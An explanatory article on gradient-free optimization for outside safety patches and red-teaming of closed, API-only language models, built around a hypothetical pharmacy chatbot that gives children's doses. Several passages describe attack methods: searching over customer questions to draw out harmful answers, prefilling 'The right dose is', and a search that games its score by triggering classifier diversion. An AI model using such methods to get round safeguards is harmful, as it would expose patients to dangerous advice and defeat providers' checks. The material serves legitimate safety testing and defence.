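# Gradient-free optimization for outside safety changes to API-only AI models

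## Closed models and optimization without gradients

Gradient-free optimization is a way to find better settings for a system when its performance can be measured but there is no way to calculate which change would improve it. Engineers have used it since the 1950s on problems where no usable formula connects the settings to the result, and it now has a newer use in AI safety. Many AI models are closed, which means that the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access to customers, who send text in and get text back. A customer who finds that such a model gives dangerous answers cannot repair the model itself, but can still change the inputs, check the outputs, and search by trial and measurement for changes that help.

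### Weights, gradients and APIs

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes what text is likely to follow. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A training procedure adjusts the weights, first on a huge body of text and then, in a shorter stage called fine-tuning, on examples of the behavior the developer wants.

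The developer starts by defining a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are bad and low when they are good. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Where the entry is positive, lowering the weight lowers the loss. In gradient descent the developer moves every weight a small step against its entry,

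θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step, and then does it again, often thousands of times. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this affordable. It works backwards through the network's computation and gets all the entries together. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*, describe the cost of derivatives obtained in this way as comparable to the cost of evaluating the function itself. So a developer who learns that its model hands out insulin doses too freely can collect examples of the right response, run gradient descent on them, and release corrected weights.

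An outsider reaches the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request, or query, sends text to the model and returns an answer, usually for a fee. The outsider cannot compute the gradient, because backpropagation needs the weights and the intermediate values of the computation, which stay on the developer's servers. Even with the gradient, the outsider could not apply it, because ordinary queries do not change the weights. Gradient-free methods work without the gradient, but they do not make the weights editable, so the outsider has to search over something else.

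Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort outsiders' access to a model into levels. Black-box access allows only queries. White-box access includes the weights, the gradients and the option of fine-tuning. Grey-box access is anything in between, for example when the developer also reveals the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. Test sets, hand-written attacks and gradient-free attacks all work with queries alone, but an attack guided by token probabilities needs grey-box access. A method described as "black-box" in a paper's title may not run on a commercial API, because some of these methods need token probabilities or need to feed in embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model turns its tokens), and a given API may offer neither.

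### A pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot built on a closed model from a large developer. It gives good answers about opening hours and whether to take a tablet with food. But it sometimes tells a parent how much of a medicine to give a child with kidney disease, a question it should leave to a pharmacist.

The chain is invented, but the fault is realistic. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, whose errors about medications included a dangerously high dose and misread research. Paola's *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (2026) reports on research that found two general chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, gave "typically suboptimal" answers to clinical questions about medicines, though most answers carried a low risk of harm to patients.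 If only a minority of poor answers are harmful, a pharmacist who tries a dozen questions before launch may well see no harmful ones.

The pharmacy is a deployer, meaning it builds a product on someone else's model and controls what passes between that model and the users. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every customer's message. It can attach reference documents, reword or block a customer's question before it reaches the model, and check the answer before the customer sees it. It can also send some conversations to a human or switch to another developer's model.

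An auditor, such as a university team or a patient-safety group, has much less access. It can question the public chatbot like any customer, and if it buys API access, it can also test the underlying model without the pharmacy's additions. It cannot edit the system prompt or install a filter, so its influence depends on someone else acting on its findings. It may also struggle to tell where a fault lies because, as Casper and colleagues point out, querying a finished system does not let an evaluator study its input and output filters separately from the rest. If the chatbot declines to give a dose, for example, the auditor sees the same refusal whether it came from the model or a filter.

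Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make the chatbot fail. A red-teamer tries brand names, misspellings, messages from a parent in a hurry, or a conversation that moves gradually from sunscreen to morphine, and records every case in which the chatbot gives a dose. A patch is a change outside the weights meant to stop one known fault. For example, the pharmacy might add a filter that replaces any answer containing both a child's age and a number of milligrams with the pharmacist's telephone number. Steering shifts the model's general behavior in a chosen direction. The pharmacy might rewrite the system prompt to make the chatbot more careful with all personal medical advice, including in answers to questions that no one has thought to test.

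A patch is easier to check than steering because it comes with a list of cases it should fix. Both can overshoot and cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. For example, a customer who asks whether the shop stocks 200 mg ibuprofen might be told to call the pharmacist.

### The loop

Nearly all systematic work of this kind repeats the same loop of proposing a change, querying the model, scoring the answers, and keeping or adjusting the change. The loop has four parts: the thing being varied, the model, a judge that scores the answers, and a search rule for choosing what to try next. The objective is the score, or whatever total the optimizer computes from many scores.

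Suppose the pharmacy assembles 200 test questions, 100 that should go to a pharmacist and 100 that the chatbot can safely answer. The search varies the system prompt. The judge, which could be a pharmacist, a simple classifier or a second language model, reads each answer. The objective, to be minimized, is the number of doses given on the first 100 questions plus the number of needless refusals on the second 100. The current prompt produces 18 doses and 4 refusals, a total of 22. A reworded prompt produces 7 and 9, a total of 16, so the search rule keeps the new wording and generates variations on it. Each round takes 200 queries to the model, not counting the judge's work, so forty rounds take 8,000.

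The same search method can be used for red-teaming by keeping the system prompt fixed and varying the customer's question to try to increase the number of doses.

Even this toy version has two weaknesses. First, the search rule relies entirely on the judge's failure count. If the judge detects doses in milligrams but misses "half a teaspoon", the search can settle on a prompt that makes the chatbot give doses in teaspoons. Second, the count is noisy, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the true failure rate is 10%, a count over 100 independent answers has a standard error of about three failures, so a drop from 10 failures to 8 is weak evidence that the prompt has improved.

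The search rule can take many forms. Direct-search methods compare results and move towards the better ones. The Nelder–Mead method, perhaps the most widely used of these, keeps a small cluster of trial points, one more than there are settings to tune, and typically replaces the worst point at each step. Model-based methods fit a quick-to-evaluate approximation to the measurements so far and search the approximation instead. Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates and generate new ones from the best. Zeroth-order methods imitate gradient descent. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes their three steps: estimate the gradient from measured values of the objective, compute a direction from the estimate, and take a step.

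Larson and colleagues treat "black-box", "gradient-free", "derivative-free" and "zeroth-order" optimization as names for one field, while Liu and colleagues make zeroth-order optimization a subset of gradient-free optimization. The narrower usage is more helpful for language models. A zeroth-order estimate compares the objective at slightly different inputs, which makes sense for a number that can be changed by a tiny amount but much less sense for a sentence. There is no intermediate text between "do not give doses" and "never give doses", so the search for a better system prompt is gradient-free but not zeroth-order in this sense. The survey by Larson and colleagues sets aside discrete problems of this sort because they have fundamental challenges of their own.

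Larson and colleagues note that optimizing without gradients is typically less accurate, more expensive or limited to smaller problems. However, it only requires an objective that produces a number, such as a pharmacist's count of bad answers. The objective doesn't need to be smooth or have a formula.

### From traffic lights to image classifiers

Gradient-free optimization is about as old as electronic computing. One of the earliest calculations on MANIAC, a computer of the early 1950s, was a derivative-free search over six variables by Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis. In the same decade, statisticians found a way to estimate a gradient from noisy measurements by nudging one setting at a time, which takes many measurements when there are many settings. Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, proposed randomly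 nudging all the settings at once, so that each estimate takes only two measurements, however many settings there are. Spall (1998), in the survey *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, applied this to the timing of traffic signals, with realistic simulations of nine intersections in Manhattan. No one had a trustworthy formula for traffic, and each measurement took days on real streets. Changing all the signals together cut the time needed to find a good overall plan from years or decades to several months. An outsider with API access to a model also lacks a usable formula and has to limit the number of measurements, which in this case are queries.

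Security researchers then turned the method on neural networks. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) queried image classifiers to find changes to a picture that a person would barely notice but that would make the classifier mislabel it. The Inception-v3 classifier takes 268,203 input values, so estimating the gradient by testing each value twice would take an impractical 536,406 evaluations for a single step. *ZOO* instead updated a few values at a time and chose the important ones first. It performed about as well as a leading white-box attack. The attacker could also see the classifier's confidence score for every label, which a chatbot's auditor often can't, and could use these scores to detect small movements towards failure long before the classifier failed.

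Defenses built from outside the model came later. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe their work as the first, to their knowledge, to defend a model through queries alone. They left the classifier unchanged and put a trained component in front of it to clean up each image. Training this component directly with zeroth-order optimization worked badly, because an image has so many dimensions that the gradient estimates were mostly noise. They therefore added an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image into a short code, and estimated gradients for the code instead. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the share of pictures that the system classified correctly with a mathematical guarantee against small disturbances rose from 19.16% with the direct approach to 54.87%. Like these researchers, the pharmacy can improve its system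 by adding parts around a model that it cannot alter. It cannot get a comparable guarantee, however, because the guarantee covers small numerical changes to an image, and a worried parent can rephrase a question in endless ways.

### Two meanings of "zeroth-order"

A good deal of recent work on zeroth-order optimization for language models is unrelated to closed models. Its users have the weights and could run backpropagation, but choose not to.

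One reason to avoid gradients is to save memory. Backpropagation has to store many intermediate values, and Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, measured it using up to twelve times the memory needed to run the model. Their method, MeZO, adds random noise to all the weights, runs the model, shifts the weights the opposite way, runs it again, and uses the difference between the two losses to decide how far to move along that random direction. This applies Spall's idea to model weights instead of traffic signals. On one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while ordinary fine-tuning could handle at most 2.7 billion. With a 13-billion-weight model, it came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, though it took 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning took 625. Researchers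 are still refining the method, and *AdaMeZO* (2026) beat MeZO on all but one task with a 1.3-billion-weight model.

The other motive is robustness, where confusion is more likely because the subject is safety. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that small disturbances to a model's numbers can undo its safety training. When they stored and ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 4-bit precision, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8% to 37%, as scored by one automatic judge. A hundred steps of ordinary gradient training on safety data lowered the 4-bit figure to 25%, and a short round of zeroth-order steps on selected layers then lowered it to about 18%. The extra round added 13% to the training time and used a third of the peak memory. The gains under milder disturbances were smaller, and a few scores got slightly worse. Zeroth-order steps did not replace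 gradient training, since on their own they converged too slowly and unstably.

The pharmacy can do none of this. MeZO begins by adding noise to the weights, which an API key does not allow. Malladi and colleagues explain why MeZO works with billions of variables by describing how the loss varies with the weights of an already well-trained model. That argument gives no assurance that a search over system prompts or customers' questions would work. The relevant methods for a closed model leave the weights unchanged and vary the text, filters and tests around the model.

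## What a commercial API lets outsiders change and measure

A search over text, filters and tests can use only the settings a provider's API accepts and the signals it returns. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have recently withdrawn or disabled several numerical settings on their newer models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also added features that help outsiders, such as labels on refusals and ways to give instructions partway through a conversation.

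### Inputs

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for one of the company's text interfaces, lists many inputs, the main one being a list of messages. System messages (which OpenAI now calls developer messages) contain the system prompt, user messages contain the customer's questions, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier answers. The outsider's program sends the whole list, so it can supply examples by including answers that the model never gave. The pharmacy can put three invented exchanges, each ending with a referral to the pharmacist, before the customer's question, and the model will tend to continue the pattern.

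The outsider can also define tools, which are functions in its own software that the model can call, such as a stock lookup. Each tool's name and description are part of the model's input, so a search can vary their wording too. A response format can require the answer to follow a template. The pharmacy could require a true-or-false field called "needs pharmacist" in every answer and have its website act on that field. The reasoning effort setting, from "none" to "max", limits how much working a reasoning model produces before it answers.

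Nearly all of this is text or a choice from a short menu. A few inputs are numbers that act on the choice of each token. The model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the chance of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + bᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + bⱼ)/T).

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the answers more varied and less predictable. The outsider can also give a token a logit bias bᵢ from −100 to 100, where −100 in effect bans the token. Two other settings cut off unlikely tokens. top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so with top_p at 0.5 the model chooses between the first two.

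Apart from attached images and audio, these are almost the only inputs an outsider can change by a tiny amount, as a zeroth-order estimate requires. They are also blunt. A negative bias on "mg" might suppress some doses, but it would also spoil the answer to a customer who asks whether the shop stocks 200 mg ibuprofen.

### Signals

A commercial API mainly returns text. A judge can score that text, so an outsider can compare system prompts, generate new wordings from the best ones, pick the best of several answers, train a filter, or run an automated search for failures. OpenAI's API also has a separate field for refusal messages, and the outsider can have a moderation model score the question and the answer. Those scores could guide a search in small steps, but a general moderation model may be of little use for detecting a wrong dose of paracetamol.

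Log-probabilities can reveal smaller differences than sampled answers can. Suppose the chatbot opens its answer with a dose 5% of the time under one system prompt and 1% of the time under another. In 20 answers under each prompt, the pharmacy would expect to see one dose under the first and probably none under the second, which is too small a difference to choose between them. If a dose always began with the same token, one query under each prompt would return log-probabilities of about −3.0 and −4.6 for that token, enough to show which prompt produces fewer doses. A red-teamer can also use the log-probability to detect small increases in the probability of a bad answer, as attackers did with the confidence scores of image classifiers.

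OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so a search for a very rare answer may get no log-probability for it. Log-probabilities from a reasoning model would also be harder to interpret, because the first word of the answer depends on the reasoning before it, which may differ between runs.

### Settings that providers have withdrawn

Anthropic has restricted sampling settings over several releases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025 in its model name, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top_p but not both. Since Claude Opus 4.7, any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k has produced an error, and Anthropic confirms in its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 that this still holds. It recommends using prompts to guide the model instead, and adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs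 on earlier models.

A low temperature reduced the noise in an optimizer's scores, and a high one helped red-teamers draw out unusual answers. An outsider who can't set the temperature has to repeat queries at the provider's default. If the chatbot gives a dose in 20% of its answers to a question, one query will probably miss the fault, while ten independent queries have an 89% chance of catching it.

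Anthropic has also removed prefill, which let an outsider write the first words of the model's answer for the model to continue. A pharmacy could use it defensively by starting every answer with "I can't advise on doses, but", and a red-teamer could use it to attack by starting one with "The right dose is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills, but Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the later models in both lines reject them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* suggests a response template in place of prefills that set a format, and a system prompt instruction in place of those that suppressed an introduction. The model may follow these substitutes imperfectly, whereas a prefill fixed the opening words.

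With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a developer can no longer force the model to call a particular tool either. If the pharmacy wants the model to call a "refer to pharmacist" function whenever a message mentions a child, it can say so in the prompt, but the model may still answer without calling the function. To guarantee the referral, the pharmacy has to make it in its own code.

The model's reasoning has become harder to see. Since Opus 4.7, the API has returned empty reasoning text by default, though a developer can ask for a summary. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a prompt that tells the model to write out its reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal. Its examples include a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering and a "reasoning" field in a template. Both are common in prompts, so an automated search for better instructions could easily propose one. The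 search would then record a series of refusals unrelated to medicine.

The most recent rules also affect tests of long conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says the API returns an error if a developer passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it after changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. An auditor can still test whether a different second message would have changed the sixth answer, but must either drop the affected reasoning or regenerate the conversation from the point of the edit, and both options change more than the message under study. Fable 5.2 also has reasoning permanently switched on, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the sampling settings.

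OpenAI's restrictions depend on whether a model is reasoning. The *Changelog* entry for GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026 states that the model supports neither custom temperature and top_p values nor log-probabilities. For the wider GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. An outsider can therefore request log-probabilities from the last three only with reasoning off, and a prompt that works well in that mode may work differently with reasoning on. The newer GPT-6.2 models, on sale since 17 November, also change what happens to stored reasoning when a developer edits something earlier in a conversation.

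Requests for log-probabilities have sometimes failed even when the API formally supported them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tested four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, the most the user tried. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives but its smaller version still failed. An optimizer that depends on log-probabilities can therefore stop working without any announcement.

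Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept temperature, top_p and top_k but ignore them, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog about Google's migration guide. An auditor could compare failure rates at five temperatures without realizing that the differences are only chance variation. Google had already introduced a separate control for reasoning depth with Gemini 3, which Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, presented as a simplification that gives developers more control.

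Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers what to use in place of the withdrawn sampling controls, prefills and log-probabilities, but their migration guides give no reason for withdrawing them.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

Managed fine-tuning lets an outsider change a closed model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them using its own computers, and the customer gets a private version to query. The pharmacy could upload several hundred conversations in which the assistant refers dosing questions to a pharmacist, and ordinary gradient descent would train the model to do the same.

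OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three steps for closing self-serve fine-tuning but gives no reason. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs.

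Fine-tuned models keep working after that, but only until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions to retire on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on one of them in the first days of January would last little more than a week. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another forum thread, one customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on it had been wasted. The customer said the only other option was reinforcement learning on o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down in October 2026.

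A deployer who still wants to change a model's weights will have to find another provider that sells the service or switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI is also closing its hosted tool for scoring model outputs and directing customers to Promptfoo, a separate product. Outsiders can still run the loop of proposing, querying and scoring, but they have to host more of it themselves.

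### Refusal labels, later instructions and fallback models

Several recent Claude models come with safety classifiers, separate components that can stop a request before the model answers or partway through. The API then returns an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category. Anthropic names five:

- "cyber", for help with attacks on computers
- "bio", for dangerous biology
- "frontier_llm", for help in building competing AI models
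- "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to get the model's reasoning into the answer
- "general_harms", for everything else in its usage policy

This partly helps an auditor tell a filter from a model. Anthropic notes that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal are both marked as refusals, but the category shows which classifier acted. However, some refusals have no category, and the explanation can change between responses, so Anthropic advises developers not to rely on its wording in their software. The labels are also coarse for many products. None of the four specific categories covers a chatbot that gives a child's dose, so a block on such a question would most likely fall under "general_harms", which also covers much else.

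Anthropic charges for refusals in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories even when the model has produced no output. Its stated aim is "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and it chose categories in which it measures few false alarms. Automated red-teaming by a well-meaning auditor looks much the same from the outside as an attack, and the auditor pays the same charge.

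Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 also accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, which Opus 4.7 rejected. The pharmacy can therefore keep its general prompt short and add "refer all dosing questions to the pharmacist" only after a customer mentions a child. A search can then test when to add the reminder as well as how to word it. OpenAI lets applications send GPT-6 further user instructions while it is still working, for example to correct a task that has gone wrong.

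Of these additions, automatic fallback has the largest effect on measurement. If a classifier blocks a request, the API can send the same request to another model and return that model's answer. Developers can accept Anthropic's recommended choice or name up to three models from a permitted list. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted models for Claude Opus 5.5, and only Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. Some refusals are final whatever the developer chooses. With the default setting on Sonnet 5.5, for example, requests blocked as "cyber" go to Sonnet 5, but those blocked as "bio" do not.

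Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to switch it on. An auditor who tests a model through the API with fallback off may therefore see a refusal where an app user gets an answer from an older model.

### Several models behind one name

The "model" that an outsider optimizes is often a system of models and classifiers. Suppose the pharmacy has fallback switched on. Let p be the share of test questions that a classifier diverts, a the rate at which the main model gives doses on the questions it answers, and b the rate for the fallback model on the rest. The measured failure rate is then

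F = (1 − p)a + pb.

Suppose a is 10%, b is 2% and the classifier diverts nothing, so F is 10%. The search then finds a new system prompt full of warnings about overdoses and poisoning, and these words make the classifier divert a quarter of the questions. F falls to 8%, although neither model has become safer. The search rule would keep the new prompt, but the gain would disappear as soon as the provider adjusted the classifier to ignore those words.

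The pharmacy can detect this because each response names the model that produced it, and it can then score each model's answers separately. It has to keep checking throughout a test, because after a fallback Anthropic sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The second half of a long test can therefore measure a different model from the first half. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal instead, so the result depends partly on how busy the servers were. Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the category of a classifier's refusal and lets a tester specify the fallback models.

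Auditors need special access to fully separate the model from its classifiers. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but lacks those classifiers, and offers it only in a limited release. An auditor without that access can measure how often Fable 5's whole system gives a harmful answer, but can't tell how the model would behave on the requests that the classifiers blocked.

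OpenAI's safeguards can also change. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told developers that its monitoring looks for signs of misalignment while the model does agent work and can stop a conversation for review. In its guide to the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes its safeguards as "continuously evolving" to withstand adversarial pressure. That is a good reason to change them, but it also means that an attack or a patch can stop working while the model's name and weights stay the same.

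At Google, even the name in a request may not identify the model that answers it. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it began automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that Gemini 4 Argon went on sale five days later, and that by 1 December Google had announced its deprecation and automatic routing too. The pharmacy's chatbot would keep running after such a change, but on a model that nobody at the pharmacy had tested.

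### Access levels and methods

An outsider's choice of methods depends on which of four kinds of access the provider offers. The table includes embeddings because some "black-box" methods require them.

| Access | What the outsider can change or see | Methods it allows | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Instructions, examples, tools and reasoning effort; answers and refusal notices | Search over wordings, choice among several answers, filters, automated red-teaming | Standard on commercial APIs, including those for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra |
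| Log-probabilities | The chances of the likeliest tokens at each position | All text-only methods, plus searches that follow small changes in the chance of a given answer | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off; unavailable on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Managed fine-tuning | The weights of a private copy, indirectly, through training examples | Gradient training that the provider runs | At OpenAI, only for active existing customers, with no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
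| Embeddings | The numbers that the model computes from each token | Zeroth-order estimates on a continuous input | Open-weight models; OpenAI's chat interface takes text, images, audio and files instead |

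## Estimating a gradient from queries alone

The accuracy of a zeroth-order estimate depends on how far the outsider changes the inputs, how noisy the scores are and, above all, how many numbers the outsider wants to adjust.

### Finite differences and random directions

Let f(x) be the objective, where x is a list of d numbers and d is the dimension of the problem. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to raise one number at a time by a small step μ and see how far the score moves:

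gᵢ = (f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x)) / μ,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This one-sided difference takes d + 1 queries for the whole gradient. A two-sided difference compares f(x + μeᵢ) with f(x − μeᵢ) and divides by 2μ. It takes 2d queries but is usually more accurate, because the curvature of f raises or lowers both scores by about the same amount and so cancels in the subtraction.

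The random-direction form moves all the numbers together. The outsider draws a random list u, takes a step each way along it, and computes

g = [(f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)) / 2μ] u.

The part in square brackets is a single number, the slope of f along u, and multiplying it by u gives a list. Each estimate takes two queries whatever the dimension, a saving that Spall used on traffic signals. For small μ, the estimate is close to (u·∇f)u, where u·∇f is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the entries of u are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then uᵢuⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Over many draws of u, the contributions from other entries therefore cancel, leaving ∇f. In practice, the outsider averages the estimates from q directions.

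Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, worked out what the estimate measures when μ is not vanishingly small. They drew u from a normal distribution and defined a smoothed objective,

f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)],

which is the average score over a cloud of points around x. The random-direction estimate is correct on average for the gradient of f_μ, whatever the value of μ. Smoothing also gives f_μ a gradient at points where f itself has a sharp corner.

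Using f_μ introduces bias because the outsider wants the gradient of f. If the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, the two gradients differ by at most (μ/2)L(d + 3)^(3/2), so halving μ halves this bound. If the curvature of f also changes gradually, there is a bound proportional to μ², which falls to a quarter when μ is halved.

### A gradient worked by hand

The function f(x, y) = x² + 3y² has gradient (2x, 6y), which is (2, 6) at the point (1, 1). Suppose the outsider can only query f and uses two-sided differences with μ = 0.1.

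Along the direction (1, −1), the two queries return f(1.1, 0.9) = 3.64 and f(0.9, 1.1) = 4.44. The slope is (3.64 − 4.44)/0.2 = −4, so the estimate is −4 × (1, −1) = (−4, 4). Along (1, 1), the queries return f(1.1, 1.1) = 4.84 and f(0.9, 0.9) = 3.24. The slope is 8, so the estimate is (8, 8). The average of (−4, 4) and (8, 8) is (2, 6), which is the true gradient.

Each estimate is poor, and (−4, 4) has the wrong sign for x, but a small step against it still lowers f. Subtracting 0.05 times the estimate from (1, 1) gives (1.2, 0.8), where f is 3.36 instead of 4, because the change in y reduces f more than the change in x raises it. The outsider has measured the slope along one line and moved down it, so the score can't get worse if the scores are exact and the steps are small enough.

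The average is exact here because f is quadratic, so its curvature cancels, and because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, so they cover the plane evenly. One-sided differences along the same directions would give (−3.6, 3.6) and (8.4, 8.4), which average to (2.4, 6). Two directions drawn at random might nearly coincide and leave the rest of the plane unmeasured.

### Small steps magnify noise

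Suppose every query returns f with an error of up to 0.1 either way. The two errors can add up to 0.2 in the subtraction, and the formula then divides by 2μ. With μ = 0.1, the estimated slope along (1, −1) could be anywhere between −5 and −3. With μ = 0.01, it could be anywhere between −14 and 6, so the outsider might step the wrong way. In general, an error of ε in each score can become an error of ε/μ in the slope.

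A good step size is therefore a compromise between curvature and noise. For one-sided differences along each coordinate, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that the error in the gradient is at most

√d·Lμ/2 + 2√d·ε/μ.

The curvature term grows with μ and the noise term shrinks, so the bound is smallest at μ = 2√(ε/L), where it is still 2√(dLε). The true gradient shrinks as the search nears the best settings, and once it is smaller than this bound, the estimates may no longer show which way to go. Overestimating the noise or the curvature leads to a poor choice of μ and makes the search stall sooner.

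Scores from a chatbot are much noisier than those from a formula. Suppose the pharmacy uses a model that still accepts a temperature setting, and it scores 100 answers at each of two temperatures to estimate how the failure rate changes with temperature. If the failure rate is near 10%, each measurement has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The slope then has a standard error of about 4 points per unit if the temperatures are a full unit apart. If they are only 0.1 apart, the standard error rises to about 42 points per unit, which makes the estimate almost useless. The pharmacy would need 100 times as many answers to make the narrow comparison as precise as the wide one.

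Some noise cancels if both queries in a pair share it. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this helps for convex objectives, where a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. When both queries use the same random sample, the number of steps needed to get within τ of the best score grows as d/τ². When each step yields only one noisy score, the number needed in the worst case is at least of order d²/τ². The pharmacy can get part of this benefit by putting the same test questions to both versions of its chatbot. But the model's tokens are also sampled at random, and the pharmacy can't count on that randomness being the same both times.

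### Why dimension matters

Even with exact scores, only one of the d components of a random direction u lies along the gradient, and the other d − 1 add error. For random directions of length √d, the variance of a single estimate is about (d − 1)‖∇f‖² when μ is small, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) has the same leading term in its variance bound. In the worked example, the two estimates missed the gradient (2, 6) by (−6, −2) and (6, 2). Each error has a squared length of 40, which equals (2 − 1) × (2² + 6²).

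Averaging over q independent directions divides the variance by q, so the squared error is about d/q times the squared length of the gradient. For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. With 192 directions the ratio d/q is 16, so the typical error is four times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to half the gradient's length would take about 12,300 directions.

Moving along each coordinate in turn takes only 3,072 directions and leaves no error from random sampling. For noisy scores, Berahas and colleagues likewise found that random directions need at least as many samples as coordinate differences to reach comparable accuracy, and considerably more in their simulations. Random directions let an optimizer take a step after two queries instead of thousands, but they point out that these steps must be about d times smaller, where d is the number of coordinates, so the search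 needs about d times as many steps.

Nesterov and Spokoiny give the same factor for the whole search, which usually takes at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. In an earlier working paper with the same title as their paper, Nesterov (2011) attributed the extra steps to the size of the gradient estimates, whose average squared length can reach (d + 4)‖∇f‖².

Duchi and colleagues proved that no method that uses only queries can avoid the penalty in the worst case. After k steps with two queries each, the remaining gap to the best score shrinks like √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for true gradients. The same accuracy therefore takes d times as many steps, because a gradient contains d numbers and a score is only one. Averaging m directions at each step improves the rate to √(d/(mk)), but each step then needs about m times as many queries, so the total stays roughly the same.

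### Searching fewer dimensions

The worst case assumes that all d inputs might matter, but many real objectives are easier to optimize. Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, captured this difference with an "effective dimension". In its simplest form, this is the sum of the curvatures of f in all directions, taken at the point where the sum is largest. Classical bounds instead use d times the largest curvature. If the curvatures fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, their sum stays below 1.65 however many inputs there are, while the classical figure for a 3,072-value image is 3,072. For quadratic objectives, Yue and colleagues showed that the number of queries the standard random-direction method needs scales with the sum. Their result for general smooth objectives still contains d, but in a term that matters less as the required accuracy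 rises.

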